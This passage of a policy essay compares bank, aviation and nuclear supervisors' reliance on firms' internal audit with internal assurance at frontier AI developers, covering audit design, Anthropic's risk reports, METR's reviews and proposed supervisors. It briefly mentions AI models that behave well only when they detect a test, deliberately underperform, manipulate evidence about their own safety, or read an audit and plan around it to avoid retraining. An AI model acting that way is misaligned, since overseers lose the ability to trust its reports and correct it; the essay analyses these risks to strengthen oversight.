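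The budget for the team's visit first fell to between 105 and 121 hours, and in September to between 64 and 81. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023) it had been about 250. For a site with two reactors, the midpoints of the budgets work out as follows:

| Check on problem correction | Hours a year, from January 2024 | Hours a year, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
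| Trend reviews | 20 | 22 |
| Follow-up of selected problems | 74 | 100 |
| Team inspection, averaged over its cycle | 125 | 24 |
| Total | 219 | 146 |

Inspectors thus have a third less time to judge how a plant corrects its problems, just as the NRC leaves more problems to the plant. The optional reviews are the more worrying change, because a regulator that inspects less has more reason to check whether the firm's own audits are any good and whether its workers feel safe raising concerns.

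The commissioners also approved a higher threshold for recording findings. A finding now generally needs to have had an actual effect, so a loss of safety margin that leaves equipment usable no longer qualifies. The plant must still correct violations, but future inspectors will have fewer written findings to help them recognise a pattern.

The NRC kept its own check in one area. Under a January 2026 decision, recorded in another of its *Staff Requirements* (2026), a white finding no longer counts against a plant's performance rating if the plant discovered the problem itself. Inspectors must still examine the plant's analysis of the cause and its corrective action before they close the matter. This rewards honesty without letting the plant confirm its own repair, which is a better arrangement than the Federal Reserve's, at least for serious problems.

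Security drills, in which a mock force attacks a plant to test its guards, come closest to replacing an inspection with the operator's own exercise. By 2028, the NRC will stop leading these drills and will instead observe while operators lead them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Observing a drill is better than reading about it afterwards, but if the operator also chooses the scenario, it may avoid the one its guards would fail.

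### Taking the work back

The FAA could withdraw Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX because it had inspectors who could issue them instead, and they did so for almost six years. It could also withdraw one function for one model and leave the rest of Boeing's delegated authority in place. The Federal Reserve can't be this selective with its grade for internal audit, because a single grade covers a bank's whole audit function.

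The NRC's commissioners told staff they could readjust the inspection programme if safety declined significantly. They also told staff to train regional inspectors for licensing work, as the agency moves resources from oversight to licensing. The staff had already warned that the cuts could significantly affect regional staffing, and they expect resident inspectors to provide the extra capacity when a plant needs more attention. If several plants got worse at once, the NRC might have the authority to inspect more but too few people to do it.

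Both agencies risk responding too late. The FAA acted on the MAX after two crashes, and a significant decline in safety at nuclear plants could take years to show in the figures. A regulator would get an earlier warning if it regularly repeated a sample of the firm's checks, and it could decide in advance how many disagreements would lead it to take the work back.

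## What internal assurance do AI developers have?

A regulator can repeat a sample of a firm's checks, or go back to doing them itself, only if it knows who does them. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published much more about how they test their models than about who checks that they follow their own safety rules. Most of what is public concerns internal assurance in a broad sense, meaning any work inside the company that checks safety and security controls for its leadership or board. Very little concerns internal audit as a bank supervisor would understand the term.

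### Schuett's case for internal audit

The main argument that developers should have an internal audit function comes from Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett 2023, revised 2024) used public information and found no developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Schuett allowed that some might have them under other names, or might not have made them public.

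He thinks auditors could help most by finding safety practices that don't work. Developers run evaluations to see whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a user obtain a biological weapon, and they use the results to decide what precautions it needs. Schuett lists four ways the results can mislead:

- The developer may never have tested for the dangerous ability.
- A result from the laboratory may not hold in the real world.
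- The people who built the model often run the evaluations, and they want to release it.
- A model might one day behave well only because it has detected the test.

For each, he suggests something auditors could do. They could examine how the developer chooses its evaluations and ask an industry body what other companies run. They could try to predict later results from early ones, to see how far to trust the early ones. They could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. With enough technical skill, they could test the model for deception themselves.

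This is very different from sampling payment approvals. An auditor who confirmed only that staff had run every evaluation on the developer's list would miss all four problems.

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework, which sets out the dangers it will test for and the precautions it will take. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all promised in their frameworks to pause work on a model if their precautions were inadequate for its abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff who judge the precautions have a strong reason to find them adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview people and read the records to see whether the judgement was genuine.

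Internal audit can also keep the board better informed. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett's example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Altman soon returned and several directors left. Schuett admits that nobody knows what internal audit would have changed, and the case is weak evidence for his proposal. Wells Fargo's internal audit function had a direct line to its board, but the directors still didn't get the information they needed.

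Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, though he notes that this isn't a typical job for internal audit. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows signs of seeking power, and the head of research threatens to fire anyone who objects to its release. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the head of research and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer would not have to reveal dangerous technical details to outsiders.

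### The limits he concedes

Audits take up researchers' time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work might have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay could also be in the developer's interest, and cites the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That is a good argument against careless launches. It is less convincing as an argument for audits of catastrophic risk, because investors may notice an embarrassing demonstration but not a dangerous capability.

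Senior managers may also capture the auditors, so Schuett wants outside auditors and testers as well. Few people know both auditing and AI, so he recommends that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. A bank auditor can compare a control with decades of accepted practice, but Schuett acknowledges that no audit methodology for frontier AI existed when he wrote, and that any new one might soon be out of date. Auditors could still check whether a developer had kept its own promises, but they would find it much harder to judge whether those promises were good enough.

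Schuett concludes that these limits don't outweigh the benefits. He may be right, but he argues by analogy with other industries, and he accepts that researchers can't study how well internal audit works at a frontier developer until one sets it up. He also expects that the first developer to do so will get good publicity, but he warns that a company can care more about being seen to be audited than about the substance of the audit.

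For that reason among others, he doesn't want to leave the decision to developers, who should not "grade their own homework". He expects governments will eventually have to regulate frontier AI and may require internal audit, as European banking rules do. In his account, supervisors add their own assurance to that of internal audit. He does not discuss when supervisors might accept internal auditors' work in place of their own.

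### What would the auditors audit?

Schuett left open how a developer should set up an internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, take up that question. They distinguish three levels at which auditors could work:

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
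|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether evaluations and safeguards reveal and restrain what a model can do | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work | At a moderate pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions, with the right information | Slowly | Low | Low |

One risk is that a customer uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. At the model level, auditors would check whether the developer's evaluations measured the model's hacking ability correctly, and whether determined users could get past its classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous answers. At the system level, they would test whether monitoring detects an attack in progress and whether the response team could stop it. At the governance level, they would look at how executives weighed the danger before releasing the model.

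Audits at each level miss something. A model audit gives the most direct evidence of danger, but a classifier that blocks every known trick won't help if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A system audit can show whether staff would notice misuse, but not how often users get around the safeguards. Governance audits are the cheapest and can be the most misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had its risk registers and incident policies in order but had not patched a known flaw in its software.

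A developer short of money or patience would be tempted to start by auditing governance and go no further. Its auditors could then truthfully report that the right committee had approved every release, but they wouldn't know whether the committee had good evidence.

### Who would do the work, and how often?

A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own staff would know the systems and could see secret material without sending it outside the company. But outsiders may not believe them, and the people best able to audit a safety control are often those who built it. Gomez and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, like those banks use. These would cause more problems at an AI developer than at a bank, because so few people understand the controls, and an auditor's knowledge may be out of date after a year away from them.

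An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, although it may also want to sell consulting services to the developer. It would know less about the technology and would need access to some of the industry's most sensitive information. A developer could start with an outside firm and move the work in-house later. The British bank Monzo began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

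Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive evidence could then stay with the developer's own auditors. They rate this arrangement best overall, but the ratings are their own judgement and do not draw on any frontier developer's experience. The arrangement also requires a clear rule about who is responsible for the conclusions. If outside specialists see only what the chief audit executive has selected, their names on a report add less assurance than they seem to.

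Timing audits is harder at an AI developer than at a bank. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases come roughly 110 days apart, or about 3.3 a year. An auditor who examined one model's safeguards each January would miss two or three later releases before the next audit. The dangers also change quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic described attackers who used its model but directed operations themselves, and in November it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

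Auditing everything every quarter would be a poor solution because safety staff would spend much of their time answering auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues would keep governance audits annual and repeat model audits when something changes, such as an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. For surprises, they suggest a narrow review lasting six to eight weeks, which would still take about half the time between two releases.

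They see promise in continuous auditing of system controls, in which software constantly tests the controls and reports failures as they occur. This spares staff repeated requests for records, but someone then has to audit the software.

### How much could the auditors see?

At an AI developer, internal auditors' usual right to see everything creates a danger of its own, because a leak of model weights could help someone cause a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four types, in roughly increasing order of sensitivity:

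- structural: organisation charts, board papers and policies
- procedural: written procedures, system documentation and evaluation methods
- operational: interviews, incident records and walk-throughs of how staff do the work
- technical: weights, logs, code and detailed evaluation results

With only the first two, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed. They need operational information to learn whether people use the control, and they usually need technical information to confirm that a technical control works. If a developer withholds this information, auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

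Developers could give auditors partial access, through different levels of clearance or a secure room from which nothing can leave. Some have already given outsiders limited access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR, another independent evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether users could retrain an open-weight model to be dangerous. METR worked from written procedures, without access to the weights, so it could comment on whether the method was sound, which would not establish that the model was safe.

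Gomez and colleagues treat these restrictions mainly as a security issue. The restrictions can also weaken the audit's independence, because the managers who decide what is too sensitive to show an auditor may be the managers under audit. An AI developer could adopt an audit charter like a bank's and have the board, rather than the research department, approve each exception to the auditors' access.

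### What Anthropic has documented

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its arrangements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, gives the central role to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, including making sure it has enough resources. The RSO also approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy when it is unclear, and receives reports that someone has broken it.

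In a bank, these would be jobs for the first and second lines. Someone who approves a release can't give the board an independent opinion on whether the approval was sound. The policy partly addresses this by letting staff report a breach to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, one of the recipients must be a director. The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports.

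Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. Its own experts assess the risks and write the draft, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the RSO decide whether it is adequate. The report and the staff's criticisms then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can elect most of the directors. This is a real safeguard because directors can read objections that the executives overruled, though they normally read them after the decision. The directors have to approve the report themselves only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

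At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so many people could notice a false statement. Unlike auditors, none of them has the job of testing the report's claims, and each may assume that someone else has done it.

Two of Anthropic's commitments come closer to internal audit. It promises to review regularly how it is carrying out the policy, and to hire an outside party about once a year to assess whether it kept the main procedural promises. The policy does not specify who does the internal review, whether they worked on the controls, or whether the board sees the result. The outside review covers procedure but not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right executives had approved a risk report on time even if the report's reasoning was wrong.

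Anthropic must arrange a separate outside review of the reasoning when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review at any time. It must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which, according to Schuett, has an explicit mandate to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. In 2025 the team reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and METR reviewed the same report from outside. This team's work is the closest thing to a model-level audit that Anthropic has described. The policy's governance section does not cover whether the team has an auditor's protections, such as a board that sets its leader's pay.

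For the most capable models, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. This resembles continuous auditing and has the same weakness. Anthropic warns that AI systems at that level of capability might manipulate evidence about their own safety, so the company would need some way to check the AI that reads the logs.

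### What a stock market listing adds

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its current members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Schuett had earlier found no board risk committee at any developer. Such a committee could receive an auditor's reports, but two part-time directors can't do the audit themselves.

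According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has applied to list on Nasdaq. Unlike the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. It is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Members of the audit committee must still be independent.

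Listed companies have to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many use internal auditors for this. So Anthropic may well end up with an internal audit function, if it does not have one already. That alone would be little evidence of safety, because auditors hired to test how the company records its revenue might never look at an evaluation for biological weapons.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

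OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) assigns much of the checking to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group oversees the framework's design and the company's compliance with it, and recommends whether precautions are good enough for a release. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board's safety and security committee can overrule that decision. The group is closer to a bank's risk department than to its auditors, because it helps shape the controls it oversees.

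Schuett described Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as concerned mostly with upholding the company's ethical principles. DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has an internal audit function that reports to the audit committee of Alphabet's board. But Alphabet is an enormous company, and having an internal audit function doesn't show that the auditors cover DeepMind's evaluations. An outsider would need to see their audit universe to learn whether it includes them.

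Microsoft is an exception to Schuett's finding, at least on paper. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 subjects the company's rules for highly capable models to independent internal audit and board oversight. AI safety is therefore part of the auditors' remit, though the framework gives no schedule for audits.

In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers went beyond particular technical claims to cover governance, company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks. The outside assurance they found was mostly model evaluations and security certificates. Developers may still be checking these things internally, since companies in any industry rarely publish internal audit reports. Bank supervisors can read those reports even when they are unpublished, but outsiders assessing an AI developer have to rely mostly on the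 public record.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act has no rule on internal audit, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to one. Developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 8 requires them to define who is responsible for managing "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and who gives the board assurance that the company is managing them adequately.

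The Code separates four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance about it. These correspond closely to a board and the three lines. One accepted way to provide the assurance is to have a chief audit executive supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". That phrase is broad, and Gomez and colleagues note that developers can choose how to structure the function and who staffs it. A company could name a committee of busy executives and argue that it was equivalent.

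California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must include the internal governance practices that ensure it is carried out and how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. But the law lets developers choose these practices, so the people who run a developer's controls may also be the ones who check those controls, as long as the developer describes this honestly. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53's outside its scaling policy, and lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside that policy.

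SB 53 is more specific about whistleblowers. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This achieves part of what Schuett wanted from internal audit, but doesn't require developers to have internal auditors. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months.

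As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and its duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The department supervises New York's banks and insurers, so it has staff who are used to judging internal auditors.

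None of the three lets an authority rely on a developer's internal assurance the way the Federal Reserve relies on a bank's auditors. They contain no test of whether the assurance providers are independent or competent, and no rule on which of the authority's own checks their work could replace. In California there would be little to replace, because the state collects reports and can sue over violations but does not send examiners to test a developer's controls. The European Commission would gain more from such a rule, because under the AI Act it can demand information and evaluate models itself.

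## Could a supervisor of AI developers rely on their internal assurance?

A supervisor can rely on a firm's internal assurance only where it would otherwise do some testing itself, and AI developers in the United States do not yet have such a supervisor. If one existed, it could learn a lot from developers' internal assurance and use it to decide where to look, but it could not yet safely drop its own tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Developers have published too little to show that their checks meet the conditions bank supervisors apply, and outsiders have already found some faults.

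### What the proposed supervisor would do

Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes a law that would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. At first they would mostly receive regular reports and spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that a developer uses internally.

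Wills favours this approach because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and officials need time to build expertise. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision of an industry only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could work.

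A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each developer its own team of examiners, who would receive information all year. The team would start by assessing how the developer manages risk and investigate further when something looked wrong, for example by trying to replicate a surprising evaluation. Its advocates accept that examiners can't read everything and will depend partly on information the developer has selected.

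Wills's summary of his case does not mention internal audit, and the advocates of continuous supervision do not say when a developer's own tests could replace an examiner's. Banking experience suggests that a supervisor under either proposal would soon need a rule on reliance, though neither proposal draws this inference. A team that starts from the developer's risk management would read internal assurance from its first week and would be tempted to skip whatever that work seems to cover.

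An earlier proposal, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), would have regulators oversee AI companies closely, perhaps with staff based permanently in the developers' offices, while independent third parties tested the models and audited the companies' governance.

Supervision might also start before there is a law. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that developers could agree to it by contract, and that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could insist on it. The paper concedes that a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. That is a particular problem for reliance, because a supervisor with only a contract may lose its access just when it becomes suspicious. A bank examiner who begins to doubt the auditors has a legal right to start testing.

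### Who is independent enough?

Many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Suppose an internal auditor holds $2 million of her employer's shares and finds a fault that would delay a major model. If the delay cut the share price by 5%, reporting the fault would cost her $100,000. The usual safeguard is to have the board set her pay, but that would not protect her from a fall in the share price.

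Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider this problem for outside auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Excluding every expert with shares might leave too few, so they would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. They would let someone who had recently left a developer do a narrow technical job on the audit but not lead it.

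A developer could apply the same rule inside the company by paying its chief audit executive in cash and requiring the specialists to disclose their holdings. Keeping people from auditing their own work would be harder. If a cooling-off period left nobody qualified to audit a safeguard, the developer would have to bring in outside specialists or tell the supervisor that it has no independent opinion on that safeguard.

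Brundage and colleagues go further and consider internal audit too close to the company to give credible assurance on its own. That standard is fair for the public, who can't see the auditors' files. A supervisor who can open the files and repeat the tests can accept less independence. The Federal Reserve relies on banks' internal auditors, even though they work for the banks, if they are independent of the managers they audit. It is hard to confirm that AI developers meet even this lower standard. Anthropic, for example, has not described an audit function that checks the decisions of the officer who approves its releases.

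### Can a model audit its developer?

AI could relieve the shortage of auditors, and Anthropic already plans to use it to search the logs of the company's development work. A model has no shares or promotion at stake, so it may look like an ideal auditor.

But the developer trains the model, writes its instructions and decides which records it receives. If the research department controls those things, the model's audit of that department is not independent, however good the work is. A model that reviews the output of a closely related model may also miss the same errors. And it may have a stake that no bank auditor has, since the audit could determine how the company restricts or retrains it. *Who Can Say No?* says that comparisons with older industries break down partly because the system under examination can read the check and plan around it.

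A supervisor could treat the model as a tool and measure how well it works. Suppose examiners secretly plant 50 faults in the logs and the model reports 45 of them, a detection rate of 90%. With so few faults, the true rate could be as low as about 78%. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault the examiners thought of, and a model that recognised the planted faults might search harder for them than for real ones. Examiners would still need people, or a model the developer does not control, to check some of the same logs.

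### A risk report that understated its subject

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is early evidence of the quality of a developer's internal assurance. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Anthropic therefore had to state in the report how close it was to the threshold.

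In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The evaluator METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

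METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

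Nobody can measure the speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An internal auditor would have had no accepted method for deciding whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

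The wording is a more serious problem than the number. Anthropic's experts had written down their doubts, but the public version gave readers a firmer answer. An examiner with both versions could have found the discrepancy in an afternoon.

METR had also criticised the previous report, from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that surveys like the one Anthropic used rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and objects that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. So by August, an outsider had already told the company that partial automation needed more attention. A bank's auditors would track a criticism like that until someone had dealt with it.

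Experts who were not internal auditors wrote the August report, and executives approved it, so the episode can't show how well an audit function would have done. It does show what a supervisor might receive from a developer that publishes more than most. The main conclusion held up, but the public wording was too confident on the point where the company had most to lose.

### Repeating an evaluation

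METR worked from Anthropic's records and from interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. It could reanalyse the company's figures but not produce its own. A supervisor who wanted to re-perform the evaluations would need access to the models.

It would also need more repetitions than a bank examiner. A transfer either had two approvals or it didn't, so a second look should give the same answer. A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a developer's staff have a model attempt a hacking task 100 times, and it succeeds 10 times. An examiner runs another 100 attempts and counts 16 successes. If the true success rate was the same in both runs, about 13%, the standard error of the difference is

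√(2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.8 percentage points.

The gap of 6 points is about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the examiner can't conclude that the staff made a mistake. With 1,000 attempts in each run and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points, and chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

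Close agreement between the examiner's score and the staff's would not show that the score is accurate either. If the staff gave the model poor instructions or too little time, an examiner who copied their method would get the same low score. To find out what the model can do, the examiner has to try harder than the staff did, preferably on a version without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that the examiner should check whether the model deliberately underperformed and whether it was trained on the test questions. They also want auditors to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses.

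Brundage and colleagues find no widely accepted auditing criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. Until such criteria exist, examiners and internal auditors can reproduce each other's figures exactly and still disagree about whether those figures show that a model is safe to release.

### What would the audit universe contain?

A developer that copied a bank's four-year audit cycle for low-risk areas would release about 13 major models between audits, at the pace Gomez and colleagues estimate. Even the Federal Reserve's shorter cycle for high-risk areas would span three to five releases.

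A count of releases also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff were already using the most capable of the three in their research. An audit universe compiled from the company's product list would omit all three, although they were its most capable models and employees used them every day.

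A developer can also overlook a group of users. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself in the August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, says the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

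Auditors who sampled conversations with the public would have found the classifiers working. They would have found the gap only by listing every way anyone can reach a model and checking one conversation from each. This work is simple, needs little knowledge of biology, and is the kind internal auditors do well.

Brundage and colleagues call the underlying mistake, judging a company by one part of it, an abstraction error. The auditor may have examined the safest product, or a configuration that staff changed the following week. Two components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in conversation but carry them out in small steps when it controls other software. A company may also protect its model weights poorly even though its public service is well guarded.

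Records of computing use could help auditors check that their list of a developer's projects is complete. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so auditors can use data-centre records much as they use ledgers at a bank. If the listed projects account for 80% of a developer's computing, the auditors should find out what used the rest. The method is still hard to apply, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take companies' figures largely on trust in all but the most demanding audits.

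They would replace the fixed cycle with different schedules for different subjects. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in how the models behave. A favourable conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. A supervisor could apply the same rule and stop relying on an audit of a model's safeguards as soon as the developer altered them. Whether an audit was "recent", as the Fed requires, would then depend on what had changed at the company since.

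### Who may see the evidence?

The evaluator METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence.

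Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding them from competitors, but not from a supervisor, who could read them in confidence as bank examiners do.

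A supervisor would differ from METR mainly in what it could require. Anthropic gave METR more than it expected, but the company could refuse individual requests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a smaller review on tighter terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a developer that allows one review when it expects to do well can decline the next, and a supervisor most needs access when a review is likely to find problems.

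Wills warns that a supervisor's copies of a developer's secrets could attract hackers. Examiners could limit this risk by inspecting the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and taking nothing away. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments in which auditors can test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer can't see the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

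Some rules could be copied directly from banking. Developers could be required to tell the supervisor when their head of safety assurance leaves, and the supervisor could meet that person alone. Congress would probably also have to protect legal advice that a developer shares with the supervisor, as it has for banks.

### Third-party audits and their four levels

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine developers, with deep access to private information. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit's conclusion is worth:

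| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | What may still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' inner workings, decision records, logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
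| 3, high | Several years | All models and processes, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote in January 2026, auditors had done a few audits at the first level. They thought the third and fourth levels might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. The cost figures are loose estimates.

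METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic do not fit neatly into the table. METR saw internal data that a first-level audit would not normally include, but it didn't test the models and studied only one question. A supervisor who read only the level on the cover of such a report could overestimate or underestimate the assurance it provides.

Brundage and colleagues say that outside auditing complements a company's internal safety work and public regulation but doesn't replace either. At the second level, outside auditors re-perform internal assurance by reproducing a sample of the developer's own evaluations and checking whether a release followed the company's procedure. Internal auditors could monitor the controls all year, and outside auditors could measure how often the internal auditors were wrong. A supervisor with few technical staff would gain most, because it would get error rates for internal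 audit, which no bank supervisor has published.

The supervisor would then depend on the outside auditors, whom the developer usually chooses and pays. Some proposals would have the state license private bodies that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this and would require liability insurance instead, so that those assessing the risk had their own money at stake. Insurers would have a strong reason to be careful about ordinary losses, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway. Some insurers also already exclude harm from AI.

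Brundage and colleagues share the worry about payment and want the industry to find alternatives before it grows much larger. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models. It still needs their permission to assess them again. A supervisor could end auditors' dependence on developers for both fees and permission by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer.

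### Where reliance could start

Suppose a developer's internal auditors have finished three audits. In the first, they checked whether the right people saw the test results before approving a release. In the second, they checked whether departing employees lose access to the model weights. In the third, they judged whether the company's evaluations would reveal if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

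A supervisor could consider relying on the first two. Each question has a definite answer that examiners can confirm from a random sample, and information security already has experienced auditors and established standards. The supervisor should do the third itself or hire specialists to do it, because it depends on judgements that few people are qualified to make and a mistake could be irreversible.

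The Fed's single grade would not allow this division. A grade for each area would suit AI developers better, provided that every grade required the auditors to be independent.

The supervisor should also record which of its own tests it has dropped, to avoid the problem at the US housing finance regulator, where examiners denied relying on auditors but often recorded no tests of their own. It could also borrow a method from aviation by having examiners and internal auditors take turns evaluating successive versions of a model, and sometimes having both test the same version. This would give the supervisor evidence about the auditors before it relied on them more.

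### Capture, cost and false comfort

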